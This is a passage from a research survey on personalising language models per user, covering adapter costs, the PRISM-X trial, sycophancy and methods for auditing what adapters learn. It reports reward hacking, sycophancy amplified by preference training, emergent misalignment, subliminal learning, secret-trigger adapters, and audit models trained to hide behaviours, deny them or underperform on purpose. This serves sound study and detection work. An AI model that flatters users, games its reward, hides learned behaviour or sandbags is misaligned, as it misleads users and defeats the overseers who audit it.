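Whether an adapter saves money depends as much on the length of the text it replaces as on the training time. An adapter can quickly become cheaper than resending a long history, but it saves almost nothing when three short sentences contain the same information. Caching can multiply the break-even point by ten. However, many providers don't cache very short prompts, so the caching figures for Ruth's profile may not apply.

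The calculation leaves out the cost of keeping adapters ready on a server and the time Ruth spends judging pairs. It also assumes both methods use the same base model. In practice, a company can send a profile to any model on the market but can train an adapter only if it has access to the model's weights or the provider offers training.

### An adapter fits only its base model

An adapter is a correction to particular weights. If a new base model's weight grids are a different size, the software can't add the adapter's numbers to them. If the grids are the same size, the addition works but the result may be meaningless, because training has given the new weights different roles. User embeddings have the same problem, since they work only with the model they were trained with.

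Replacing the base model therefore means training each person's adapter again. For a million people at 20.4 seconds each, that takes another 237 days of machine time, and the company must have kept everyone's original data. With a hypernetwork, the company can instead retrain one network and use it to generate new adapters.

When another company owns the base model, that company decides when to replace it. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations* page, OpenAI began closing its self-serve fine-tuning platform on 7 May 2026 by turning away organisations that had never used it. On 2 July it excluded those that hadn't run a tuned model in the previous 60 days. The remaining customers will be unable to start new training jobs from 6 January 2027.

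Existing tuned models will work only until OpenAI retires their base models. It has scheduled the tuned versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 and GPT-4.1 nano to shut down on 23 October 2026. OpenAI normally gives at least six months' notice before retiring a generally available model. That is enough time to rewrite a prompt, but after January a customer won't be able to train a replacement on the same platform.

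OpenAI's decision to close the platform isn't evidence that training for individuals costs too much, because OpenAI gave no reason in its notice and the platform served organisations that tuned models for their own products. Google's Android platform, by contrast, supports LoRA adapters for the language model on the phone. Someone who keeps an adapter and a downloaded copy of its base model is safer still, because no provider can switch that copy off. But that person would have to train again to use a better model later, while Ruth could paste her three sentences into the new one.

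## Does per-person training produce answers that people prefer?

Training a model for Ruth is worth the money only if she likes its answers better. Most of the tests described so far instead measure how well a method predicts choices that people have already made, or how closely a model's text matches what a person wrote, and many of the people were simulated. In the PRISM-X trial, the closest thing to a direct test of whether people prefer the answers, Kirk and colleagues invited the people who had supplied the training data to talk to the resulting models and judge them.

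### Four models, judged blind

The 1,500 participants in PRISM rated models' answers in late 2023. In September 2025, 530 of them came back. Their countries of birth numbered 52 and their countries of residence 32, though nearly half lived in the UK or the US. Each of them compared four models:

| Model | Training on PRISM choices | Information about the person |
|---|---|---|
| Generic | None | None |
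| Pooled | DPO on everyone's choices | None |
| Per-person | P-DPO on everyone's choices | A user embedding |
| Prompted | None | Text in the system prompt |

The first three models were versions of Llama 3.1 with 8 billion weights. The prompted model was either the same Llama or a version with 70 billion weights. For half the participants, the prompt contained only demographic facts such as age, gender and employment status, in about 175 tokens. For the other half, it also included a profile that GPT-4o had written from the person's stated preferences, conversations and ratings, for an average total of 581 tokens.

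Everyone in this trial shared one set of tuned weights, and the only part specific to each person was the mix of shared components in their embedding. The trial did not test private adapters, which might have done better or worse.

Each participant went through four rounds. In one they could talk about anything, and in the others they were asked to discuss their values, a controversial matter, or their emotional wellbeing. PRISM had covered all of these except wellbeing. In each round the participant wrote an opening message, saw four answers under anonymous labels in random positions, and picked a favourite. They then talked to all four models side by side for at least two minutes, ranked them, rated them from 0 to 100, and stated the most they would hypothetically pay for a weekly subscription.

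| Measure | Generic | Pooled | Per-person | Prompted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Favourite first answer, % of rounds | 22.0 | 28.5 | 31.8 | 17.7 |
| Odds of ranking first, relative to generic | 1 | 1.6 | 1.7 | 0.8 |
| Rating out of 100, relative to generic | 0 | +4.3 | +5.8 | −3.6 |
| Weekly payment, relative to generic | 0 | +$0.33 | +$0.43 | −$0.22 |

Both tuned models beat the generic model on every measure, including in conversations about wellbeing, and the prompted model lost to the generic one on every measure. But most of the per-person model's lead came from training on PRISM at all, rather than from per-person training. In the final rankings, participants placed the per-person model above the generic one an estimated 59% of the time, and the pooled model above the generic one 58% of the time. The per-person model beat the pooled one 51% of the time, plus or minus 2 points.

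The gap is also small on the other measures. After a correction for the number of comparisons, the per-person model's leads in first choices (p = 0.054) and weekly payments (10 cents, p = 0.052) just miss the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance. Its 1.5-point lead in ratings is significant (p = 0.035).

Even that lead may be partly due to technical failures. In about 7% of conversations, at least one message from the model was an error notice. The pooled model failed more often than the others, and a failure on the first turn lowered a model's score by about 56 points. Kirk and colleagues got the 1.5-point lead by adjusting statistically for these errors. When they dropped the affected conversations instead, the lead was 0.9 points, and when they dropped every participant who had met an error, it was 0.4. Both tuned models still beat the generic one in every version of the analysis.

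Several things could explain why the personal part added so little. PRISM has only about 46 ratings per person, which is little data by the standards of the earlier sections, and Eldagla and colleagues found almost no personal signal in it with a different method. Kirk and colleagues suggest that people share enough preferences for pooled training to serve most of them well. They also point out that when people returned to their topics from 2023, the pooled model may already have handled those topics the way they liked.

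### How much of the difference is length?

The tuned models' first answers were longer, averaging 355 characters, compared with 306 for the generic model and 262 for the prompted one. Each extra 100 characters was associated with 1.57 times the odds that a participant would choose the answer.

These figures allow a rough prediction of the results from length alone. The prompted model's answers were 44 characters shorter than the generic model's, which predicts odds of being chosen 0.82 times as high. The actual figure was 0.80. The tuned models' answers were 49 characters longer, or about eight words, which predicts odds 1.25 times as high. The actual figures were 1.31 for the pooled model and 1.46 for the per-person model. Length could therefore account for nearly all of the prompted model's deficit, most of the pooled model's lead, and somewhat more than half of the per-person model's lead.

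This calculation may give length too much credit, because longer answers can also be better. But Kirk and colleagues' regressions also suggest that length affected people's preferences. After they adjusted for length, the prompted model's disadvantage in choices and rankings was no longer statistically significant, and the pooled model's advantage shrank sharply. The per-person model still had a statistically significant lead over the generic one on all the main measures.

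They take that remaining lead as a sign that the embeddings captured individual tastes beyond a liking for long answers. The comparison with the generic model can't establish this, because the per-person model had also learned from everybody else's choices. A better test would be to give each participant the per-person model with a stranger's embedding. If people liked its answers as much as the ones produced with their own embedding, the embeddings would not be tailoring answers to the individual.

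Ruth wants short answers, so an average preference for long ones matters little to her. A per-person model that had learned her taste would have written shorter answers for her and longer ones for others. The averages don't show whether people who wanted brevity got shorter answers.

### Why the trial doesn't compare weights with text

It is tempting to read the results as a victory for weights over text, since the per-person model came first and the prompted model last. But those two models differed in two ways. One had pooled training on PRISM and the other didn't, and one received an embedding while the other received text. Arranging the models by both differences shows the gap in the design:

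| | No personal information | Embedding | Text about the person |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training on PRISM | Generic | Not tested | Prompted |
| Training on PRISM | Pooled | Per-person | Not tested |

The comparison lacks a model with both pooled training and a profile in its prompt. Only comparing that model with the per-person one would hold the pooled training constant while changing the form of the personal information. Pooled training added 4.3 points and the profile text subtracted 3.6, which would put the missing model 0.7 points above the generic one. That sum is an unreliable estimate because the text seems to have lowered the score mainly by making answers shorter, and a model that had learned from PRISM to write longer answers might not have reacted the same way.

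Ratings also depended on the kind of text in the prompt. Answers averaged 52 out of 100 when the prompt contained only demographic facts, and 59 when it contained a written profile. The per-person model averaged 65, which puts the generic model at about 59 as well. The written profile therefore made little difference to ratings, while the demographic facts lowered them. But participants picked the two kinds of prompted answer as their first choice about equally often.

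Model size is a further limitation. Kirk and colleagues call their prompted models a non-competitive baseline and expect prompting to work better with leading commercial models, which follow instructions much better than a 2024 Llama model. Within the trial, however, the odds that participants would choose the prompted model's first answer were 30% lower with 70 billion weights than with 8 billion. The prompts were also an untuned first attempt.

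PRISM-X therefore provides evidence that training a small open model on the choices of a varied group of people produces answers that those people prefer, and that adding a small personal embedding improves the answers slightly, if at all.

### Sycophancy and short-term approval

Kirk and colleagues also used GPT-5.4 to grade the models' answers from 1 to 10 on four traits. Sycophancy covers excessive agreement, unearned flattery and avoidance of disagreement. Relationship-seeking means acting as a companion instead of a tool, for example by claiming shared experiences. Specificity means giving concrete advice instead of platitudes, and opinionatedness means taking a clear position. The table compares the two tuned models with the two untuned ones. It also shows the change in rating that was associated with each extra point of a trait, at equal length and with the other traits held constant.

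| Trait | Change with tuning | Rating points per point of the trait |
|---|---|---|
| Specificity | +0.46 | +4.9 |
| Sycophancy | +0.50 | +2.3 |
| Relationship-seeking | +0.63 | +1.1 |
| Opinionatedness | −0.11 | No clear effect |

Tuning made the models both more useful and more ingratiating, and participants' ratings rose with both. Multiplying the two columns gives a rough idea of how much. The increase in specificity goes with about 2.2 extra rating points, and the increases in sycophancy and relationship-seeking together go with about 1.8.

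These averages show that anyone who trains a model on preference pairs, personal or not, should expect some flattery. They include the pooled model, so they aren't evidence that the personal embedding made flattery worse.

The timing of the judgements helps to explain this, because participants rated each model minutes after first using it. Suppose Ruth asks whether a date in an article is right, and she is fairly sure it is. One answer praises her memory and agrees. The other says that the sources conflict and that she should check. She may well prefer the first at the time. If the date is wrong, she finds out weeks later, when a reader complains. By then her choice is already in the training data, and DPO makes answers like the one that misled her more likely. Companionable answers have the same advantage, since they are pleasant immediately and any dependence on them takes months to develop.

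Kirk and colleagues describe a self-reinforcing cycle in which training amplifies the qualities that win approval and crowds out others, which then appear less often in the answers people judge next. They also found a faster version of this cycle within single conversations. When a participant became one point more sycophantic towards a model, the model's next message was 0.15 points more sycophantic on average. A one-point increase in the model's sycophancy predicted a 0.06-point increase in the participant's.

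The trial didn't follow people long enough to measure harm. Kirk and colleagues cite other research from 2026 which found that sycophancy reduces prosocial behaviour and that repeated contact with relationship-seeking AI can lead to emotional attachment.

Training on one person's approval could make the problem worse. *One Adapts to Any* warns that a reward model fitted only to a person's past feedback may amplify that person's extremes. Such a model also learns from few examples, so its scores contain more mistakes. The language model can exploit these mistakes to earn a high score without doing what the score is supposed to measure, which researchers call reward hacking.

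If the model keeps learning from the person it talks to, reward hacking can amount to manipulation. Suppose a certain kind of emotional appeal wins the approval of one user in a hundred and annoys the rest. Pooled training would teach a model to avoid the appeal, because 99 people's choices count against it, but training only on that one user's choices would teach the model to use it. This can happen without any intention to manipulate, as long as the appeal raises approval more reliably than a better answer does.

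PRISM-X couldn't have detected this, because its models learned from judgements of other models' answers in 2023 and didn't learn during the trial. It did show that flattery affects approval, which is one of the conditions for the problem.

*One Adapts to Any* suggests keeping personal rewards within set limits, or combining them with a shared safety model that blocks unsafe answers. The limits could reduce the more extreme pandering. The safety model would probably miss the wrong answer about Ruth's date, because that answer is polite and looks harmless.

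### What participants thought of the methods

After the conversations, participants rated six ways of personalising a model for usefulness, comfort and the control it left them. Kirk and colleagues averaged the three into a score from 0 to 100:

| Source of the personalisation | Kind | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions the person writes | Active | 76 |
| The person's ratings of answers | Active | 73 |
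| Full chat history | Passive | 64 |
| Demographic facts | Passive | 61 |
| Psychological characteristics | Passive | 50 |
| Physical reactions seen by a camera | Passive | 36 |

Active methods, which require the person to say or judge something, averaged 74, compared with 53 for passive methods, which infer preferences without asking. People could see how passive methods were useful even when they disliked them. Chat history, for example, scored about 71 for usefulness but only 58 for control.

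Kirk and colleagues observe that per-person training from ratings is among the methods people find most acceptable. Written instructions scored slightly higher, though, so the survey gives no reason to train a model's weights rather than use them. Participants objected to systems inferring things about them without their knowledge. The description of learning from ratings left out whether a person could later see or undo what the model had learned, and including this might have changed the scores.

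92% of participants agreed that the statement of preferences they wrote in 2023 still applied, even though daily use of language models had risen from 5% of the group to 32%. Kirk and colleagues sorted the individual preferences into 20 themes, and only the wish for personalised guidance became significantly more common, rising from 42% to 50% of participants.

This stability helps both methods, because neither a written profile nor old training data will go out of date quickly. But people may readily agree with a general statement that uses their own words. Some participants also softened a rule or limited it to certain situations, and small edits like these can still matter.

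### Simulated users get the averages right and the individuals wrong

Many of the methods in earlier sections got their best results with simulated users, so Kirk and colleagues checked how well a simulation would have predicted the results of their trial. They had GPT-4o play each participant, using that person's demographics, stated preferences and description of their values. GPT-4o ranked the four models after reading the participant's real conversations in one version, and after holding its own conversations with the models in the other.

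For the group as a whole, the simulations did very well. The strength of each model as estimated from simulated rankings correlated with the human estimate at 0.98 or higher. For individuals they did poorly:

| Who predicted the participant's favourite model | % correct |
|---|---|
| Chance | 25 |
| Simulation with its own conversations | 32 |
| Simulation that read the real conversations | 40 |
| The participant's own ratings | 69 |

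The last row measures participants' consistency. In 69% of rounds, the model a participant rated highest was also the one they ranked first, so even a perfect simulation couldn't be expected to do much better.

The simulated users also strongly favored the model in the first position, a bias that people lacked. When they held their own conversations, they ranked the first model best 45% of the time and the last model best 7% of the time. They flattered the models far more than real people did, scoring 3.4 for sycophancy against 1.2, and raised fewer awkward subjects such as abortion or immigration.

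A simulation of this kind can show that tuned models beat untuned ones, but it is a poor guide to whether a method has learned what Ruth in particular wants. The version given the real conversations even ranked the pooled model above the per-person one, reversing the small difference that matters most here. GPT-4o is an old model, and Kirk and colleagues note that researchers have since built more sophisticated simulators.

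### When a generic baseline does as well

The small gap between pooled and per-person training appears in more than one study. In *The Reward Model Selection Crisis in Personalized Alignment*, Rezk, Pan and colleagues (2025) compared several personalised reward models with a generic one trained on everybody's choices. They first measured how accurately each method predicted the choices of people outside the main training data, after adapting to a few pairs from each person.

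On PRISM, the generic model predicted 77.9% of choices correctly and the personalised ones between 52.8% and 74.3%, but this test used only one pair from each of 139 people. On all the available test pairs the gap was smaller, with the generic model at 64.5% and the best personalised one at 62.7%. The best personalised models again did better when the differences between people were strong and simple. On a version of the Reddit summaries in which people differ on one simple matter of style, the top two scored 83% and 87%, compared with 74% for the generic model.

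Rezk and colleagues then asked whether a reward model that predicts choices well also helps produce better text. They used each reward model to guide a language model while it wrote. At every step, the software takes the most probable next tokens, adds a multiple of the reward model's score to each token's log-probability, and picks the token with the highest total. They built a data set called Pref-LaMP from researchers' abstracts and titles. The language model wrote a title for each abstract, and they measured the word overlap between that title and the author's own.

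They compared this with a much simpler method. Software retrieved eight of the person's past preference pairs that were relevant to the new abstract and added them to the prompt as examples.

| Weights in the language model | No personalisation | Guided by the generic reward model | Guided by the best personalised reward model | Retrieved examples in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 40.3 | 41.4 | 41.4 | 40.0 |
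| 1.5 billion | 43.8 | 45.5 | 45.5 | 44.0 |
| 3 billion | 44.9 | 45.1 | 45.2 | 46.8 |
| 7 billion | 45.5 | 46.0 | 46.0 | 48.9 |

The best personalised reward model did no better than the generic one at any language model size. Examples in the prompt did little for the two smallest language models but gave the best results for those with 3 billion weights or more. The set-up may partly explain this difference, because the reward models stayed at 0.5 billion weights while larger language models could make better use of the examples.

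The reward models' accuracy barely predicted which would produce the best titles. Some models with accuracies 20 points apart produced nearly identical text. The experiment also showed clear reward hacking. Rezk and colleagues used each reward model to compare the titles it had guided with unguided ones. With the largest language model, one generic reward model scored its guided titles higher 99.8% of the time, even though they had slightly less in common with the authors' titles than the unguided ones did. A method evaluated this way can therefore score almost perfectly without improving the text.

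Text did better than the alternatives in this experiment and worse in PRISM-X, but the two results are compatible. Rezk and colleagues supplied examples of the person's actual choices, while Kirk and colleagues supplied a description of the person. The alternatives also differed, since nearly all the personal methods in the first study left the language model's weights unchanged, while PRISM-X changed them. Similarity to a title that someone wrote also isn't the same as that person's preference, since Ruth, for example, might prefer a better headline than her own.

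Before PRISM-X, Salemi and Zamani compared retrieval with trained adapters in *Comparing Retrieval-Augmentation and Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning* (2025) as ways to personalise a model while protecting the user's data. PRISM-X instead tests whether the user likes the result.

*Personalized Alignment Revisited* (Kang, 2026) describes the evidence for personalised methods as mixed and looks for a theoretical explanation. Like PReF, it assumes that each person's reward is a weighted sum of shared functions. Kang proves that a simple learner's total error stays below a fixed limit, however long it runs, if users differ in every direction of taste that could change which answer is best for someone. Otherwise, its total error keeps growing, at least in proportion to the logarithm of the number of interactions. Users don't need to differ in directions that never change anyone's best answer. The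 experiments use simulated users who fit the assumptions, so they don't show whether a shortage of the required differences explains the results on PRISM.

### Judging answers by one person's criteria

*Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, April 2026) is a benchmark that removes most of the overlap between personal and general taste. It has 2,830 questions, each from a different user, along with criteria for what that user wanted from an answer. Gemini 3 Flash wrote two answers to each question, one that met the criteria and one that deliberately avoided them. A reward model passes if it prefers the first answer.

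Human annotators rated the answers in each pair from 1 to 5. Answers that met the criteria averaged about 4.9 for personal fit, and the others about 1.5. Ma and colleagues say that the answers differ only in personal fit, but the annotators also found those that missed the criteria somewhat less helpful, at 4.3 to 4.6 compared with 4.9 to 5.0. General quality is therefore enough to tell some of the pairs apart.

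The best score on any of the three subject areas was 75.9%, by Gemini 3 Flash. The models in the main test received no information about the user, so this score measures how well a model can judge answers without knowing who is asking, not the limit of personalisation. When Ma and colleagues gave Gemini the user's criteria, it scored between 97.8% and 99.1%. Gemini had written the answers from those same criteria, which may have made the task easier for it, but the difference is too large for that to explain much of it. A current model has little trouble applying a person's criteria when they are given in words.

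Inferring a user's criteria from their history was harder. Adding ten of the user's past questions directly to the input made ordinary reward models less accurate. Ma and colleagues then trained a separate model to turn the history into a list of likely criteria. Giving the reward models this list restored the lost accuracy, and they often scored higher than they had without any history.

They also report that their benchmark is better than earlier ones at predicting which reward models will lead to good answers. The evidence is thin, because it comes from six reward models and the rank correlations are only 0.26 and 0.37, where 1 is a perfect match. One of the six scored between 49% and 59% on the benchmark, not far from guessing, yet came second both at picking the best of 16 answers and when used to train a language model. This agrees with what Rezk and colleagues found. Choosing correctly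 between two finished answers and helping a model write a good one are different abilities, so a high score on the first is weak evidence that Ruth would notice an improvement.

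## Can anyone see what the model learned about a person?

Even if Ruth likes her model's answers, she may want to know what it has learned about her. Three separate problems make this difficult: her choices may fit several explanations, the numbers that training produces have no labels, and the company that runs the model usually doesn't give her access to them. Solving one doesn't solve the others. For example, even a perfect reading of her adapter wouldn't show whether what the model had learned was true of her.

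### Four choices with several explanations

Suppose Ruth has judged four pairs of answers and picked the shorter, blunter one each time. A system like PReF, described earlier, gives her one weight for brevity and one for bluntness. If each answer she picked scores 1 point higher than the other on both traits, the predictions for these pairs depend only on the sum of the two weights. The table shows four sets of weights, each adding up to 2. A fifth pair, which she hasn't judged yet, offers a short, gentle answer and a long, blunt one.

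| Explanation | Brevity | Bluntness | Chance of each of her four choices | Chance of picking the short, gentle answer in the fifth pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likes short answers | 2 | 0 | 88% | 88% |
| Likes blunt answers | 0 | 2 | 88% | 12% |
| Likes both equally | 1 | 1 | 88% | 50% |
| Likes short answers, dislikes blunt ones | 3 | −1 | 88% | 98% |

All four explanations fit Ruth's choices equally well, and the last is close to what she has wanted since she changed her mind. The system will still settle on one. PReF chooses equal weights because it penalizes large ones (1² + 1² is less than 2² + 0²), not because of any evidence about Ruth. With an adapter, the choice depends on the base model and the details of training.

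This ambiguity is easy to overlook because language models are good at suggesting reasons for a choice. In *Whose Boat Does it Float?*, Balepur, Padmakumar and colleagues (2025) gave nine models questions with two answers each and asked them to describe, in one sentence, a user who would prefer a given answer. They did this for both the answers people had chosen and the ones people had rejected. One question was whether brownies would be suitable for a school cake drive. Someone who values simplicity might prefer a plain yes, while a practical person might prefer the answer that also mentions packaging.

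GPT-4o then read each description and guessed which answer the described user would like. With descriptions by the best open model, Llama 3.1 405B, it picked the intended answer 91% of the time, and its accuracy was only about 6 points lower for rejected answers than for chosen ones. A PhD student who rated 80 descriptions found both kinds plausible, although those for rejected answers seemed to fit fewer people.

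A model could therefore have explained Ruth's choices almost as convincingly if she had made the opposite ones. This doesn't matter for Balepur and colleagues' purpose, since they use the descriptions as training data and need only plausible users, but it is a problem for anyone who wants to know what is true of Ruth. Balepur and colleagues suggest asking people directly for their reasons in specialised, subjective areas. One sentence from Ruth about her reasons would give the system more information than ten more pairs in which the short answer is also the blunt one.

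### Describing the choices in words

Two methods look for patterns across a set of choices. *Inverse Constitutional AI* (Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues, 2024) turns the choices into a short list of written principles. A language model reads each pair of answers and proposes principles that could explain the choice, such as preferring the more polite answer. After software removes near-duplicates, the language model applies each remaining principle to every pair, and the method keeps those that reproduce the most choices.

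In one test, researchers reversed people's choices so that a model following its usual preferences would mostly be wrong. GPT-4o matched 27% of the reversed choices without principles and 66% with principles derived from 65 other pairs. The method can therefore find preferences that contradict the model's own. The researchers also derived three principles for each of two users, one from 9 choices and the other from 12. Each user's principles helped a model reproduce that user's choices but not the other user's.

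That last result is weaker than it looks, because there were too few choices to set any aside for testing. Suppose the method tries 50 irrelevant principles on nine choices, and each principle favours either answer at random. There is a 63% chance that at least one agrees with eight or more of the choices. Findeis and colleagues acknowledge that several lists may explain the same data equally well, and that a principle can match someone's choices without being the reason for them. A list also doesn't specify what to do when its principles conflict, for example when the answer with sources is also the longer one.

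*What's in My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) analyzes the differences between the two answers in each pair. Software turns each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then subtracts one list from the other. A small network called a sparse autoencoder learns to express these differences using 32 features, of which about four are active in any pair. A language model reads pairs in which a feature is strong and describes that feature in words. A regression then estimates how much each feature changes an answer's chance of being chosen over another answer of the same length.

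The early steps don't use anyone's choices, so the company could run them on Ruth's pairs before she judged any. If brevity and bluntness always went together in those pairs, the company could add pairs that separate the two. Ruth's few pairs would be too little data to learn the features from, so the company would first have to learn them from many users' pairs.

The features capture a good part of what drives people's choices. Across seven data sets, they achieved on average 67% of an ordinary reward model's improvement over chance. For 5,000 pairs, people had also written down why they chose as they did. At least one active feature matched the stated reason 60% of the time, compared with 33% for four random inactive features.

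But a feature can predict choices and still mislead. In the Community Alignment data, an answer that emphasised sustainability was 34 percentage points less likely to be chosen. Three quarters of the annotators placed themselves in the political centre or on the left, so hostility to environmentalism is an unlikely explanation. Movva and colleagues looked at the pairs of answers and concluded that sustainability wasn't relevant to the questions. A profile that recorded "dislikes sustainability" would have fitted the choices but been wrong about most of the annotators.

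Readable features also let a developer choose what to personalise. Most annotators in the same data preferred bulleted lists, but an estimated 18% preferred paragraphs. Fitting a separate weight for each person on only this feature improved predictions by about 1% after 16 conversations per person. The gain is small, but the developer can adapt the format of answers without personalising political content.

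### Why an adapter can't be read like a list

These methods describe Ruth's choices, but a model trained on those choices may have learned something else. The private adapters described earlier contain 4.19 million numbers each. They are hard to read mainly because a LoRA correction is the product of two grids, and many different pairs of grids have the same product. For example, if A is the row (1, 2) and B is the column (3, 4), their product is a grid with rows (3, 6) and (4, 8). Doubling A to (2, 4) and halving B to (1.5, 2) gives the same product. Two adapter files can therefore contain different numbers and behave identically, so no single number in either file has a meaning of its own.

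The products are no easier to read. Each one changes the model's internal calculation by an amount that depends on the input. These adapters make such changes in 64 places, and the earlier changes affect the later ones. Ruth's taste for short answers might be stored as thousands of small changes that together make the model more likely to stop after two sentences.

Researchers can look at a model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing a text, instead of its weights. In *PerFit*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) measured how information about a person shifts these activations. For each user, they averaged the activations at the end of the user's questions, once with the questions alone and once with relevant personal information added, then subtracted the first average from the second.

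The model's activations shifted in one common direction for almost everyone, and individual differences appeared in other directions. On three tasks, between one and four directions accounted for 80% of the variation. Reaching 95% took 20 directions for news categories, 203 for scholarly titles and 177 for tweets. The common shift probably makes up much of the first 80%, so what is distinctive about a person would be spread among the many smaller directions. Some of the common shift may come from adding any text to a prompt, whoever the text is about.

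Liu and colleagues then built a two-stage training method. It first learns a shared correction to the activations from everybody's data, then a small personal correction for each user. For tagging films, the personal correction has about 65,000 numbers instead of 4.19 million, and accuracy was 63%, compared with 60% for private adapters. On paraphrasing tweets, the method did slightly worse than private adapters.

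Ruth couldn't read this smaller set of numbers either. The shared and personal shifts came from adding text about a person to prompts, and a model trained on Ruth's choices might store that information differently from how a model handles it when reading a prompt.

### Training can teach more than the examples show

Someone who read all of Ruth's pairs might still miss something the model had learned from them. The best-known example is emergent misalignment, which Kutsyk and Zieliński (2026) describe in *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports*. A model trained on narrow examples of bad behaviour, such as insecure code, begins to behave harmfully on unrelated subjects.

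In subliminal learning, a model picks up a trait from training examples that look harmless. In 2025, Cloud, Le and colleagues told a model to love owls and had it write sequences of numbers. A second model, trained only on those numbers, named owls as its favourite animal much more often than before. The effect depended on the two models sharing a base model.

Neither result applies directly to Ruth, who has 220 pairs of ordinary answers. Those experiments used thousands of examples, and emergent misalignment started from harmful ones. But per-person training can easily meet one condition for subliminal learning, because the answers people judge may well come from a model related to the one later trained on them. If the model that wrote the answers had an unwanted trait, Ruth's choices might pass it on. Finding out whether this happens would take an experiment with a few hundred preference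 pairs.

Small data sets can teach a model unusual behaviour. Kutsyk and Zieliński trained a model to reply in French whenever a rare marker appeared in the prompt, using 500 examples, 150 of them in French. Personalisation can also teach unusual behaviour, as the empty summaries in Li and colleagues' simulation show.

Side effects are common in adapters that people train for everyday purposes. Yoshida, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and colleagues (2026), in *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning*, downloaded 213 adapters from Hugging Face, a site where people share models. Many of the adapters had no particular connection with safety. The researchers gave each adapted model and its base model 1,523 harmful requests in 13 categories, then compared how far each one complied. Their results imply that safety had shifted noticeably in 35% to 52% of the adapters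 held out for testing, some for the better and some for the worse. These adapters came from many kinds of training, so the figures are weak evidence of how often a personal adapter would have such effects.

### Asking the model and testing it

The easiest way to inspect a model is to ask it what it has learned, but this works badly. In *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025) made 4,760 small adapters. Each caused a model to bring up one topic, such as basketball, but only when the prompt began with a secret code. When asked what topic they had been trained on, the models gave answers that scored 1.21 on a five-point scale, close to the minimum.

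Yoshida and colleagues asked adapted models whether they had become safer, riskier or neither. Qwen models were right 13% of the time and Gemma models 29%, while guessing would give 33%. Ruth's model has no secret code, so it might do better. But if it describes her as liking short answers, that description may come from the current conversation, or from what most people like, rather than from anything stored in her adapter.

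Testing what the model does is more reliable. A tester can give it matched prompts or answers that differ in only one respect. After DPO, the tester can use the margin formula to make this test precise, by calculating the probability of two answers with Ruth's adapter switched on and off. The adapter favours the answer with the higher log-ratio of "on" probability to "off" probability.

Suppose β is 0.1 and we compare two gentle answers, one short and one long. If their log-ratios are +3 and −5, the margin is 0.8, and the adapter implies a 69% chance that Ruth prefers the short one. If a blunt answer and a gentle one of equal length have log-ratios of +1.5 and −0.5, the margin is 0.2, and the adapter implies a 55% chance that she prefers the blunt one. This adapter would have learned mainly that she likes brevity. A real test would average over many questions, because incidental differences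 in wording also affect the result for a single pair.

Without access to the model's probabilities, Ruth could ask the same questions with personalisation on and off and compare the answers. By the earlier calculation, about 20 clean comparisons would reveal an 80/20 difference.

Behavioural tests miss whatever the tester doesn't think to ask about. Goel and colleagues had another model read the answers to 20 ordinary questions and guess the hidden topic. Its guesses scored only 1.38. When the questions included the secret code, the guessing model did about as well as the best method in the study. Ruth would have to include the kind of questions she asks for her junior colleagues, because the model may have learned a different tone for those.

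### Training a model to report what changed

The best method in that study, which Goel and colleagues call Diff Interpretation Tuning, trains an additional adapter to make a model describe its own changes. They trained one reporting adapter using 4,660 of their adapters, whose topics they knew, and tested it on the remaining 100. Its answers scored 4.76 out of 5. A second reporting adapter could summarise the news stories that other models had been trained on.

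Neither reporter worked on the other's task. The topic reporter scored 1.25 on news stories, and the news reporter scored 1.22 on topics. The method could identify what a model would do but not when. In 100 attempts on each of five models, it never recovered the secret code that triggered the behavior.

In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) made the training much more varied by using hundreds of models with different kinds of known behaviour. They tested the result on AuditBench, a collection of 56 models that other researchers had trained to have a worrying behaviour and to deny it. An AI agent investigated each model and made ten guesses about its behaviour. At least one guess was right 59% of the time with the reporting adapter and 53% of the time with the next-best tool.

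False reports are the main weakness. The adapter tends to generate descriptions of behaviours used in training even when a model lacks them. Shenoy and colleagues applied it to two models that deliberately underperform on tests. This behaviour was reported in 33% of responses about those models, but also in 16% of responses about models that don't do this. If one model in ten deliberately underperformed, a single report of it would be right only about 19% of the time.

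Kutsyk and Zieliński tested the same kind of adapter on seven hidden behaviours. Its rate of correct reports ranged from 100% for some behaviours to zero for others. Where the rate was near zero, more than 95% of the reports described a behaviour the model didn't have. Their alternative, SAR, trains a new reporting adapter for each model, using that model's own training data. It compares the model's activations on its training prompts with those on ordinary prompts, then trains the adapter to keep the difference active while the model answers questions about itself. SAR detected all seven behaviours and roughly halved the rate of false reports.

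Reporting adapters would suit personalisation in one respect, because they work across many adaptations of the same base model. A company with a million personal adapters for one base model could train adapters for simulated users with known tastes, train one reporter on them, and use it for everybody. The high initial cost that Shenoy and colleagues mention would then be small per person.

A preference for shorter answers is much subtler than a habit of mentioning basketball or switching to French. A reporter trained on strong, simple tastes might attribute those tastes to people who don't have them. SAR has a different problem with Ruth's data. Most of her questions are about checking facts, so the difference between her prompts and ordinary ones might mainly reflect fact-checking rather than the style she prefers.

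### Looking inside while the model works

Yoshida and colleagues built a reporting adapter that receives each layer's original output and the fine-tuning adapter's correction as separate inputs, so it can compare the two. On fine-tuning adapters not used in its training, it correctly reported whether a model had become safer, riskier or neither 73% of the time for Qwen and 61% for Gemma.

That is far better than asking the model directly, but always answering "unchanged" would have scored 65% and 54%. This comparison understates the reporter's usefulness, because it found some of the rarer changes, which a fixed answer always misses. When both the adapters and the categories of harm were new, the reporter's accuracy fell to 56% and 52%, against 48% and 51% for the fixed answer.

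Another approach is to look for the parts of a model that matter for one person. In *Preference Heads in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026) studied attention heads, the many small units that determine which earlier words the model draws on. They switched off one head at a time and measured how much this lowered the probability the model gave to text a particular user had written. Only a small number of heads mattered for each user, and users shared few of them.

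The work suggests where a model processes personal information, but not what that information is. Finding that a certain attention head matters for Ruth wouldn't show whether it handles her preferences about length, tone or subject. The models were also given a user profile as text, with no further training, so the findings don't show what a model would store if it were trained on someone's choices.

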